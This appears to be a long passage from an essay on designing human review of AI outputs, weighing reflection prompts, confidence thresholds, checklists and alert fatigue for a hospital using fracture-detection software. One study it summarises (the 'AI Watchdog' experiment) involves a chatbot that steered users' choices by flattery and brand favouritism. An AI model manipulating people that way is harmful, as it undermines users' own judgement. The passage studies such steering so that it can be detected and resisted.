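If the box opens only on kinds of image with many earlier errors, the doctors will soon learn what it means and may start to doubt correct readings. With eight corrections, the benefit disappears if they change 5% rather than 2% of their correct readings of older patients to wrong ones.

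The hospital's record should count errors in the doctors' final readings, not in the software's labels. Checking 50 readings of each type can usually distinguish a 3% error rate from a 20% one. If the hospital treats five or more errors as a sign of a high rate, it has about a 2% chance of misclassifying either type. A doctor's memory of recent cases is much less reliable. In any three readings of older patients, there is about an even chance that none is wrong, so she could easily think that such readings need no extra care.

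The hospital should also keep following up some readings of younger patients, even though the box no longer opens for them. Otherwise, it will not notice if a software update or a new group of doctors raises the error rate for these patients.

### The machine's stated confidence

Case type is only a rough guide to which cases need review, because a type with a 20% error rate still has four correct readings for every wrong one. If the machine gives a confidence score with each answer, those scores could help reviewers narrow the choice.

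In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied how people respond to this information. They asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each as true or false. An AI based on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, gave the probability that each statement was true. Participants could also search the web, and they earned bonuses for accuracy.

Participants spent about 40% less time on statements when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Even so, they overruled the AI too often rather than following it too closely. Whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had accepted its answer.

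Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people overrating their own information rather than underrating the AI's. They also estimate that the reduced effort only modestly lowered the quality of people's own information. A prompt urging these participants to question the AI's confident answers would probably have made matters worse.

People were most useful when the AI was unsure. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI's answer was no better than chance. A second experiment used this finding to decide which statements people should judge. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided alone.

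| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI's answer | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People judge everything with the AI's answer | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people see its answer on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about improved accuracy by 2.6 points and cut the time people spent by more than half. Showing people the AI's answers on the remaining statements made no measurable difference, presumably because an answer close to 50% contains little information.

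The experiment suggests where to put a reflection prompt, although it did not test one. If a person must approve every decision, a prompt is more likely to help when the machine's confidence is low. When its confidence is high, it may be better to prompt only reviewers who are about to overrule it. The experiment did not try this, and such a prompt could also discourage reviewers from catching the machine's rare high-confidence errors.

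An AI's stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the AI is right. The researchers had the correct answers to about 42,000 statements and used them to adjust the AI's raw probabilities. A hospital would need its own record of the AI's errors to know whether it is wrong on one image in 20 when it is "95% sure". Even then, a trigger that skips confident answers leaves the errors among them without a second look, which may be unacceptable if those errors are missed fractures.

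The threshold also needs updating as machines improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

Unlike the people who checked emissions figures, participants in this experiment saw the correct answer after every statement, but practice made little difference to their accuracy. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment cannot show what they would have done without it. But they evidently kept overruling an AI that was usually right, even after repeated corrections.

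### Disagreement and the reviewer's own doubt

Disagreement is the easiest trigger to use once a person and a machine have answered independently, because software can compare the two answers immediately. But as the tie-breaker simulations showed, it doesn't flag any case in which both make the same mistake. A type of case with many shared errors therefore needs a prompt even when the doctor and the software agree.

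Reviewers can also easily report their doubts. The Hamilton residents partly sensed which of their diagnoses were weak, so prompting doctors when they say they are unsure should find more errors than prompting them at random. But it would miss many confident mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment, 16% of the statements that people called definitely true were false, and 29% of those they called definitely false were true.

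Measuring how long people hesitate can't replace asking them. The people checking emissions figures spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on right ones. They also spent the same time on answers they got right as on those they got wrong. A reflection prompt that opened after a long pause would therefore have been little better than one that opened at random.

### Harsh and lenient verdicts

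The machine's recommendation could also trigger a second look. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece each reviewed one piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was too harsh for some teachers' pieces, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for others, which deserved a 2. Teachers were told, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair grade.

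When teachers saw a proposed grade that was too harsh, their own grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.39 points if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that chance could explain.

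The effect of the label on harsh grades appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though some of these differences are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers accepted harsh grades because they thought the AI was competent, but the teachers rated its ability below a colleague's. They also gave those ratings after choosing their own grades, so the ratings are weak evidence of what influenced them.

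*The harsh verdict gets a pass* concludes that people should check an AI's negative verdicts against the source, though it notes that nobody has tested whether this helps. The grades suggest giving priority to lenient verdicts instead. Although the AI label made harsh errors harder to correct, teachers who saw it still ended up further from the fair grade when the proposal was too lenient than when it was too harsh.

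Part of that gap may be deliberate kindness rather than missed errors, since several teachers wrote that they take illness or a student's home life into account. But a school that wanted accurate grades would have no reason to check only the harsh ones. The hospital likewise needs to count the wrong readings of each kind that remain after the doctor has finished, and assess how much harm each kind does. Doctors accept "no fracture" more readily from software than from a colleague, but that does not by itself show that it is the riskier label.

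## Fitting the prompt to the reviewer's engagement and workload

A hospital can use its record of past errors to identify which images need a second look, but the same prompt will appear for an attentive doctor in the morning and for a bored or rushed one in the afternoon. The correction rate depends on how often the doctor actually re-examines a case when prompted, and how often she then finds the error.

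Disengaged reviewers seem to have the most to gain from a reflection prompt, because they miss many errors they could have found. But they may also be the most likely to click past it. Engaged reviewers will use the prompt, though they have already caught much of what a second look would reveal. Reviewers who are willing but overloaded have no attention to spare for the prompt, and any time they give it leaves less for the next case.

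With some invented figures, the engaged doctor benefits most:

| Doctor | Wrong readings per 1,000 | Share she re-examines when prompted | Share of re-examined errors she corrects | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Engaged | 40 | 60% | 30% | 7 |
| Overloaded | 100 | 5% | 50% | 2 to 3 |

If a better prompt got the disengaged doctor to re-examine 30% of her cases, she would make 15 corrections and benefit most. Who benefits most therefore depends on how much a prompt can change what people do. That differs between reviewers who generally dislike effort, those whose attention has briefly lapsed and those who lack time.

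### People who enjoy thinking

The best-known evidence on lasting differences comes from the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which forcing designs made people answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Participants also answered four questions measuring Need for Cognition. The researchers split them at the median score and compared the halves. These are the results for meals on which the AI was wrong:

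| | High group, explanations | High group, forcing | Low group, explanations | Low group, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

In the last row, the high group's improvement was statistically significant, but chance could explain the low group's. Both groups became much better at spotting the right ingredient, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. People often summarise these results as "only keen thinkers benefit", which is therefore too strong.

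A result that is significant in one group but not in the other also does not show that the groups differ. In the last row, the high group gained 9 points and the low group 3. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly 8 points on that 6-point gap, so the true gap could be zero.

The groups seem to have diverged after they found the error. With forcing, people in the high group who spotted the right ingredient chose the best replacement almost four times in ten, compared with about one time in four in the low group. The high group was also better at the task overall, so skill may explain this gap as well as enjoyment of thinking does. The distinction between finding an error and correcting it is useful for oversight, because a reviewer who only has to stop a wrong output and pass it to a colleague does not need to know the right answer.

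In the second row, keen thinkers given explanations alone accepted the AI's wrong ingredient far more often than the low group did, largely because the low group made more mistakes of their own. A manager who measured only over-reliance would have judged the weaker reviewers to be more independent.

Keen thinkers gained most from forcing but also minded it most. Their average trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5 and their willingness to make frequent use of the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44, while less keen thinkers' ratings did not measurably change. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might therefore suit less motivated people, who could benefit from them and still accept them. The experiment did not test this, and its less keen thinkers were fairly careful, since the researchers had already excluded the most careless participants.

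Other results give little support for sorting reviewers by personality. In a loan-approval task, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people with high and low Need for Cognition. In a simulated online contracting task, messages promoting a decision aid improved decisions mainly among people with low Need for Cognition, probably because a decision aid reduces the thinking people have to do, whereas a forcing function adds to it.

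Professionals may also accept more friction than volunteers. Riva, a researcher interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects them to be more willing to tolerate it in high-stakes work such as healthcare, while users of consumer software usually abandon tools that demand mental effort. This is an opinion about willingness, and even doctors who are willing to make the extra effort may not have time for it.

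### Feeling able to reason alone

The same person can engage with one case and give up on the next. De Jong, Paananen and two colleagues examined this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), using partial explanations, which give part of the AI's reasoning and leave the person to work out the rest. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that participants engaged with the task when they felt able to reason independently and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. Need for Cognition affected the results much as it did in the meal experiment.

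This is awkward for designers because people may give up on the cases where they most need to notice a mistake. An unanswered prompt is also poor evidence of laziness, since the trainee may have skipped it because she had nothing to write.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue that people behave this way because they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Across five experiments with 731 people, they found that over-reliance was affected by the difficulty of the task and of the explanation, and by the money at stake. They suggest that many explanations have failed to help because they did not make the AI's answer much easier to verify. On this view, the hospital can raise engagement without changing anyone's character. If checking a label means opening three windows to find an earlier scan,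 putting that scan beside the new image may help more than any question.

People who dislike mental effort tend not to use optional help. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026), 142 people made decisions about exercise prescriptions with randomly assigned types of AI support. When help was available on request, people with low Need for Cognition seldom asked for it, while those with high scores were more than twice as likely to ask.

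The researchers then trained a program on these records to choose the kind of support for each decision, based on how certain the AI was, an estimate of what the person knew, and their Need for Cognition. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants made more accurate decisions with the version trained to raise accuracy than with any fixed kind of support or with support chosen at random. This is good evidence for varying the support but weaker evidence for varying it by personality, because the program adapted to several things at once and most of the gain may have come from knowing when the AI was uncertain.

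### Long watches and rare targets

Even a motivated and capable reviewer finds it hard to keep looking for something that rarely appears. Psychologists call the drop in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s with a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small, regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. People watched for two hours and were meant to report each double jump. They missed about 15% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

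One explanation for the decline is that monotony lets attention wander. Another is that sustained watching is tiring, as people who stare at a quiet screen often report. A bored watcher may benefit from something extra to do, while an exhausted one needs a break. Some of the decline may also come from a change in expectations, since a person who has seen almost no targets for half an hour becomes more reluctant to report one.

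People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants look for tools in artificial pictures loosely modelled on luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rarest.

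Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013 Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported that radiologists missed 12% of breast cancers when half of the images in a set showed one, but 30% when the same images were mixed into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

The prevalence effect makes reviewers more likely to miss rare targets, but that alone does not make a prompt after every image worthwhile. Suppose 10 bags in 1,000 contain a weapon, and a screener misses three and raises no false alarms. She passes 993 bags, three of them wrongly, which is an error rate of 0.3%. At the correction and reversal rates used for the doctors, 20% and 2%, a prompt after every "clear" would find 0.6 weapons per 1,000 bags and cause about 20 needless searches. Leaving aside the time they take, the prompts are worthwhile if missing a weapon is more than 33 times as bad as a needless search.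 At an airport, it surely is. A bank checking small card payments might reach the opposite conclusion.

### A chance to correct the last answer

Some misses may come from responding too quickly. After fifty pictures without a target, a person can get into a rhythm of pressing "absent" and press it again just as they notice the target. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their previous answer. With that option, participants no longer missed rare targets much more often than common ones. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had seen many of the "missed" targets but had answered too fast.

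Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe challenged this in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). They gave people the same option to correct their answers in a harder search, closer to real baggage screening, and the prevalence effect remained. Correction evidently fixes hasty keypresses, which may account for most misses in a simple display. In a cluttered bag, people also stop searching before they reach the weapon, and they do not correct their answer because they believe it is right.

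The two papers are compatible, and designers can use both. A "back" button that lets the doctor reopen her last image is worth having because it takes almost no effort to add, interrupts nobody and lets her correct slips. It will not help her find fractures in parts of the image she never looked at. To find those, she needs something that directs her eyes to the unsearched part, or a change in what she expects to find there.

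### Planted threats in baggage screening

Airports try to change that expectation with threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports it, she learns from a message that the threat was artificial, and she checks the bag again with the image removed. If she passes the bag, a message shows her what she missed. The method gives her more targets to find, prompt feedback on each one and a reason to think any bag might contain one. It also gives the airport a record of how many planted threats each screener catches.

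The best experimental support for the idea is indirect. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misses, most of which failed. They succeeded when they interrupted long stretches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. Afterwards, people kept reporting more of the rare targets, even without feedback. The bursts made people more willing to say "present" but no better at telling whether a target was there, so the method also causes some extra false alarms.

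Inserting an occasional threat image may not be enough. If the software adds one to every fiftieth bag, targets appear in only 2% of bags. In the 2005 experiment, people still missed 16% of targets when targets appeared in 10% of pictures. Short practice sessions with many threats might work better than occasional ones spread through the day, but a supervisor would have to take screeners off the line for them. Screeners may also learn to recognise the inserted pictures, in which case their scores would rise while real weapons still got through.

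A hospital could do something similar with old X-rays whose fractures doctors have since confirmed. It would have to keep them out of real patients' records and tell the doctor right after she answers that the case was a test. Bainbridge's objection to making a computer fail on purpose also applies if the planted case carries a wrong software label, since the doctor might conclude that the software is worse than it is. Planting a difficult image with no label avoids this, but it trains her to search the image rather than to doubt the software.

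### When the prompt competes with the task

When a reviewer is overloaded, however, prompts take time away from the first reading. Suppose the doctor has four hours to read 60 images, or four minutes each. If she spends 30 seconds on a prompt for every image, she has only three and a half minutes left for each first reading, unless the hospital extends her shift or sends her fewer images.

The formula for the gain from a second look assumed a fixed initial error rate, but reviewers can make more errors when they hurry. With an error rate of 20%, the box added 24 correct readings per 1,000. If the shorter first reading raises that rate to about 23%, the benefit disappears. A trial that gives participants unlimited time would not detect this.

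The pathologists who estimated numbers moved further towards the machine's figure when under time pressure, but *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) found a more complicated pattern among people solving logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance. Some kinds were more useful under time pressure than without it, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the assistance differently from people who did not. Following a reliable machine is a sensible way to save time. Time pressure does most harm when the machine is wrong and the reviewer would have noticed with a little more time.

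A required response can also take attention away from the warning. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 150 people who chatted with an AI that tried to steer their choices, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. One group got no help and followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A second group saw a dismissible warning when the software detected steering, and followed 53.7%. A third group saw the same warning but also had to write a reply, and followed 63.0%.

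The nine-point difference between the two groups with warnings could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that writing did harm. It does count against the assumption that more effort gives more protection. The researchers suggest that writing a reply used up attention people needed to judge the message, but they did not measure cognitive load. They also counted an unanswered question as resistance to the AI. People left 18% of the decisions unanswered in the last exchange of each task, so some of the apparent resistance may have been fatigue.

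Deeper prompts can also lead people to answer fewer of them. In *ReflectEd*, Sakib, Tarin and colleagues (2025) gave 20 students a week to design posters in pairs and sent them reflection questions between meetings. Students with the regular questions completed 97% of the exercises and took about three minutes over each. Those with a deeper programme, which included an extra exercise near the end, completed 80% and took nearly four minutes over each. The deeper group wrote more concrete plans, but the study was tiny and the students could choose when to answer. An emergency doctor with a full waiting room would probably skip more.

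De Jong points out that organisations often buy AI tools to increase output and then set targets that leave little time for reflection. If a hospital counts images per hour, a doctor who takes reflection prompts seriously will look slow. Rewording the prompts will not resolve that conflict, so the hospital has to change the target or accept that she will learn to click through them without reflecting.

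### Accountability, incentives and feedback

Reviewers may try harder if they know they will have to explain the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report an event or gave a wrong instruction. Students who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have the same effect. A manager who praises quick approvals could therefore make reviewers feel accountable without making them check carefully.

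Professionals have been harder to influence this way. In an earlier simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling airline pilots that they would be accountable made no measurable difference to their errors, although pilots who felt more accountable on their own did check the automation more. Perhaps the pilots already assumed they were responsible, so a reminder added little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

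Financial incentives also have mixed effects. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that payment affected over-reliance, but the bonus for the most accurate 10% of people checking emissions figures made no difference. Such a bonus gives most people little reason to work harder on any one case, especially if they never find out whether they were right.

Shaw and Nave combined incentives with feedback in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved short reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. They could consult an AI assistant secretly instructed to answer some problems correctly and others wrongly. Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. Consulting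 it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

Given those two figures, access to the AI raised overall accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 38% of the time. Uncritical adoption is a poor habit, but it can still produce good average accuracy, which may be why people keep doing it. It becomes dangerous when the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

In another experiment, participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They did better, but wrong AI answers still lowered their accuracy. Because payment and feedback were introduced together, the results do not show which of them helped. In the experiment with time pressure, correct AI answers recovered some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, and wrong ones again lowered accuracy. People with low Need for Cognition and high trust in AI were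 the most likely to follow its answers.

For a hospital, giving doctors feedback is more practical than paying them for each correct reading, which would be expensive and could tempt them to choose easy images. The hospital can, for example, tell a doctor that a later scan showed a fracture she had missed. Feedback helps only if it arrives while she still remembers the case, and only for errors that somebody eventually discovers.

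### Ticking a checklist and carrying it out

Surgery has the most evidence on what happens when an organisation requires a pause. Under the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, the team stops before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They check details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether any instruments are missing.

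Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world adopted a surgical safety checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) made the same comparison in 101 Ontario hospitals, across more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and chance could explain both changes. The Ontario data are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to a fifth, but not with the near-halving in the earlier study.

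Ontario's hospitals reported that their teams almost always used the checklist, so low reported use cannot explain the disappointing result. They also had lower death rates to begin with, which left less to improve. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered, trained their teams and knew that researchers were watching, and the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the checklist.

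How teams used the checklist probably mattered too. Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations on children at a hospital that had recorded 100% compliance. No team carried out every item, and the average team completed about 4 of 13. In five English hospitals, Mayer and colleagues (2016) found that teams used the checklist in 97% of operations but completed all of it in only 62%. Complications were less common after complete checklists than after incomplete ones (11% compared with 17%).

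That last comparison somewhat overstates the checklist's benefit. Teams that complete every item may be better organised in other ways, and a team trying to save a bleeding patient may have no time for the list and a patient who is already likely to have complications. But the observations alone show that completion records are not a reliable measure of checking, because a surgical team, like Bainbridge's operators with their logs, can tick "confirmed" while somebody is still looking for the consent form.

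The surgical items that matter most also have an advantage over "Are you sure?" because they require a specific action. Confirming the patient's name requires somebody to read a wristband, and counting sponges produces a number that another person can check. A mark on the doctor's X-ray also gives a colleague something to check.

### Choosing for three kinds of reviewer

If the doctor has too little to find, a prompt after every image without a fracture only adds another repetitive click. She needs shorter reading sessions, a button for correcting slips, and practice cases with more fractures than her usual work and immediate feedback on what she missed. If she has hours with nothing to read, the hospital could also give her other work and have her return to the images in batches. It would need to limit how long each batch could wait, because a patient with a fractured spine can't be left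 until the afternoon session.

An overloaded doctor needs less work before anyone asks her for more reflection. The hospital can limit prompts to the few kinds of image with many correctable errors, keep the response to one click and put the earlier scan on the same screen. It can also adjust the prompts to the length of her queue, which it can observe, rather than to her personality. As the queue grows, the hospital should drop the lowest-yield prompts first. But once the queue reaches a certain length, it should bring in a second doctor, because otherwise there would be the least checking on the days when mistakes are most likely.

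The trainee needs one arrangement to protect patients and another to help her learn to read X-rays. De Jong suggests that withholding the AI's answer may help novices develop their own reasoning, while experts may find it tedious. On old cases, the trainee can practise answering before she sees the AI's answer, because her mistakes hurt nobody and she can check her reading against the known outcome. On live cases, she should send doubtful images to a senior colleague without having to justify it.

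How much she would learn that way is uncertain. In the exercise-prescription experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people learned measurably more from support chosen to promote learning than from support chosen for accuracy, but only in the first experiment and only if they had low Need for Cognition. The hospital should therefore test her on new images without the software before it stops sending her doubtful cases to someone else.

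## Limiting how often people are interrupted

Even a doctor with time to spare will eventually stop reading a prompt that is almost always unnecessary. Psychologists call this fading response to a repeated signal habituation. It limits how many prompts a hospital can usefully show, even if each one takes little time to answer.

### A day of 400 decisions

Suppose reviewers in a hospital department make 400 decisions a day, and 8 are wrong. If a prompt follows every decision, only 2% of the prompts are warranted, meaning there is an error to find. To raise that share, the hospital needs a detector, which is any rule or program that picks out suspicious decisions.

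A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that it flags. A detector that catches 6 of the 8 errors with a false-alarm rate of 10% also flags 39 of the 392 correct decisions. It therefore produces about 45 prompts a day, of which 13% are warranted. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it produces about 14 prompts a day, of which 43% are warranted.

The warranted share is the initial error rate among the prompted decisions, so a designer can compare it with the break-even error rate. The break-even rate is 9% for reviewers who, as in the earlier examples, correct 20% of their wrong answers and change 2% of their right answers to wrong ones.

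| Prompts appear on | Prompts per day | Warranted | Errors never flagged | Corrections | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 400 | 2% | 0 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| Flagged decisions (6 errors caught, 10% false alarms) | 45 | 13% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Flagged decisions (6 errors caught, 2% false alarms) | 14 | 43% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Flagged decisions (4 errors caught, 2% false alarms) | 12 | 34% | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

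The last row shows what usually happens when a hospital tries to reduce false alarms without buying a better detector. Most detectors score each decision and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses some real errors.

If corrections and reversals matter equally, the stricter threshold is slightly better than the looser one with 45 prompts, with a net gain of 0.6 right decisions a day instead of 0.4. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a reversal, the looser threshold is better, and its 33 extra prompts take about 17 minutes. The reviewers may also look less carefully at unflagged decisions, as with unhighlighted text.

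The table is based on the assumption that reviewers respond to the four-hundredth prompt as they did to the first. If they become less responsive, prompting on every decision looks even worse. A detector that catches 6 of the 8 errors leads to more corrections than 400 prompts do if reviewers are more than a third more likely to correct each error it flags than they would be with a prompt on every decision.

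### Three reasons for ignoring a prompt

A reviewer may dismiss a prompt because she has stopped noticing it (habituation in the narrow sense), because she has concluded from experience that it is probably a false alarm, or because she has too many prompts to sort the important ones from the rest. Changing the prompt's appearance might help with habituation, but restoring her confidence in the prompts requires a better detector, and relieving the overload requires fewer prompts.

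Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate some of these causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software had shown them about 1.27 million reminders, for things such as vaccinations and blood tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

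Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats.

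If the extra reminders caused the fall in acceptance rates, adding one can reduce the number that clinicians accept. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.60 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers her acceptance rate to 14%, she accepts 0.56. However, Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not change how many reminders anyone received, so other differences between the clinicians may explain part of the fall.

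People may pay little attention to repeated reminders because their answer has not changed. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time. This is reasonable if the patient has already refused a vaccine, and a reminder that could record the refusal would not need to appear again.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually began ignoring new reminders. Only one of the six reminders showed an early peak followed by a drop, the one for flu vaccination, which many patients had probably received elsewhere by late winter. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, though, and clinicians who saw thousands of alerts a year may already have been used to the format before the new reminders appeared. But in a randomised study that the paper cites, doctors' responses to alerts about patients who might join a clinical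 trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

### Override rates for drug alerts

Earlier studies cited by Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. Those figures include justified overrides as well as careless ones.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those. Most overrides therefore seem to have been sound, at least in the pharmacists' view. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* similarly found that only one in eleven of the alerts it examined needed action before the patient's next regular visit. In the others, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert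 did not apply.

The reasons prescribers give are less informative. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Their most common explanation, in 33% of cases, was "will monitor as recommended". That is a good reason if they did monitor the patient, but it is only a stated intention.

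Accepting an alert can be equally uninformative. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which came with a drug order already ticked. When doctors accepted this default, they signed the order only about a third of the time. A hospital that counted clicks on "accept" would have overstated how many patients got the drug.

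Alerts can do good even when doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. If doctors override 90% of alerts but heed the 10% that matter, the alerts work, though they waste a lot of time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that dismissing false alarms can become so automatic that doctors dismiss true ones too.

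Some false alarms come from bad timing rather than bad detection. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asked doctors to verify a patient's home medicines, which appeared if a doctor opened that step before the pharmacist had finished with it. The medicines needed verifying, but the doctor could not usefully do it yet.

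When alarms sound too often, staff may disable them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from patient monitors, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff exhausted by alarms deliberately disabled them, so the alarms could no longer catch any problems.

### The drug alert that doctors could not click away

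If people dismiss alerts too easily, a designer may want to make them harder to dismiss. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of this idea at two Philadelphia hospitals. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

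About 2,000 clinicians took part. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered the two drugs together, as was the hospitals' usual practice. In the other group, the software blocked the order. Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or by stating in the alert window that they were prescribing the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

The block made clinicians much less likely to reorder the drug. They did not reorder it within ten minutes after 57% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% of equivalent orders in the control group. The effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

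But the investigators also looked each month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and found four. One patient's antibiotic was three days late, a critically ill patient did not get preventive antibiotics, and two patients went without warfarin for one and three days. None of the four had a recorded infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The hospitals' ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the alert would work that its members questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical.

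The trial counted an alert as successful if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so it could not distinguish a doctor who abandoned a dangerous order from one who failed to obtain an urgently needed drug. The four patients were about 8% of the 52 whose treatment set off the alert. Strom and Schinnar do not claim to know whether the block did more harm than good, because nobody had checked how many patients bled after receiving both drugs.

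### Browser and phone warnings

Security researchers have studied habituation in the narrow sense more directly than hospital researchers have. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to computer warnings over five working days. Attention declined as the warnings were repeated, but recovered at least partly between days. It declined much less when the warnings varied in appearance.

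The same researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their phones. People became less likely to heed warnings about risky permissions as the weeks went by, but the decline was again smaller among those whose warnings varied in appearance. Changing a warning's appearance gets people to look at it, but if the warning is usually false, they will only find that out sooner.

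In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people answer the same pop-up box repeatedly before its text changed. With more repetition, the share who responded to the change fell by about two-thirds. More people responded when they had to wait before closing the box. Such delays are more practical for rare prompts than for frequent ones, because ten seconds per prompt adds little more than two minutes to a day with 14 prompts but over an hour to a day with 400.

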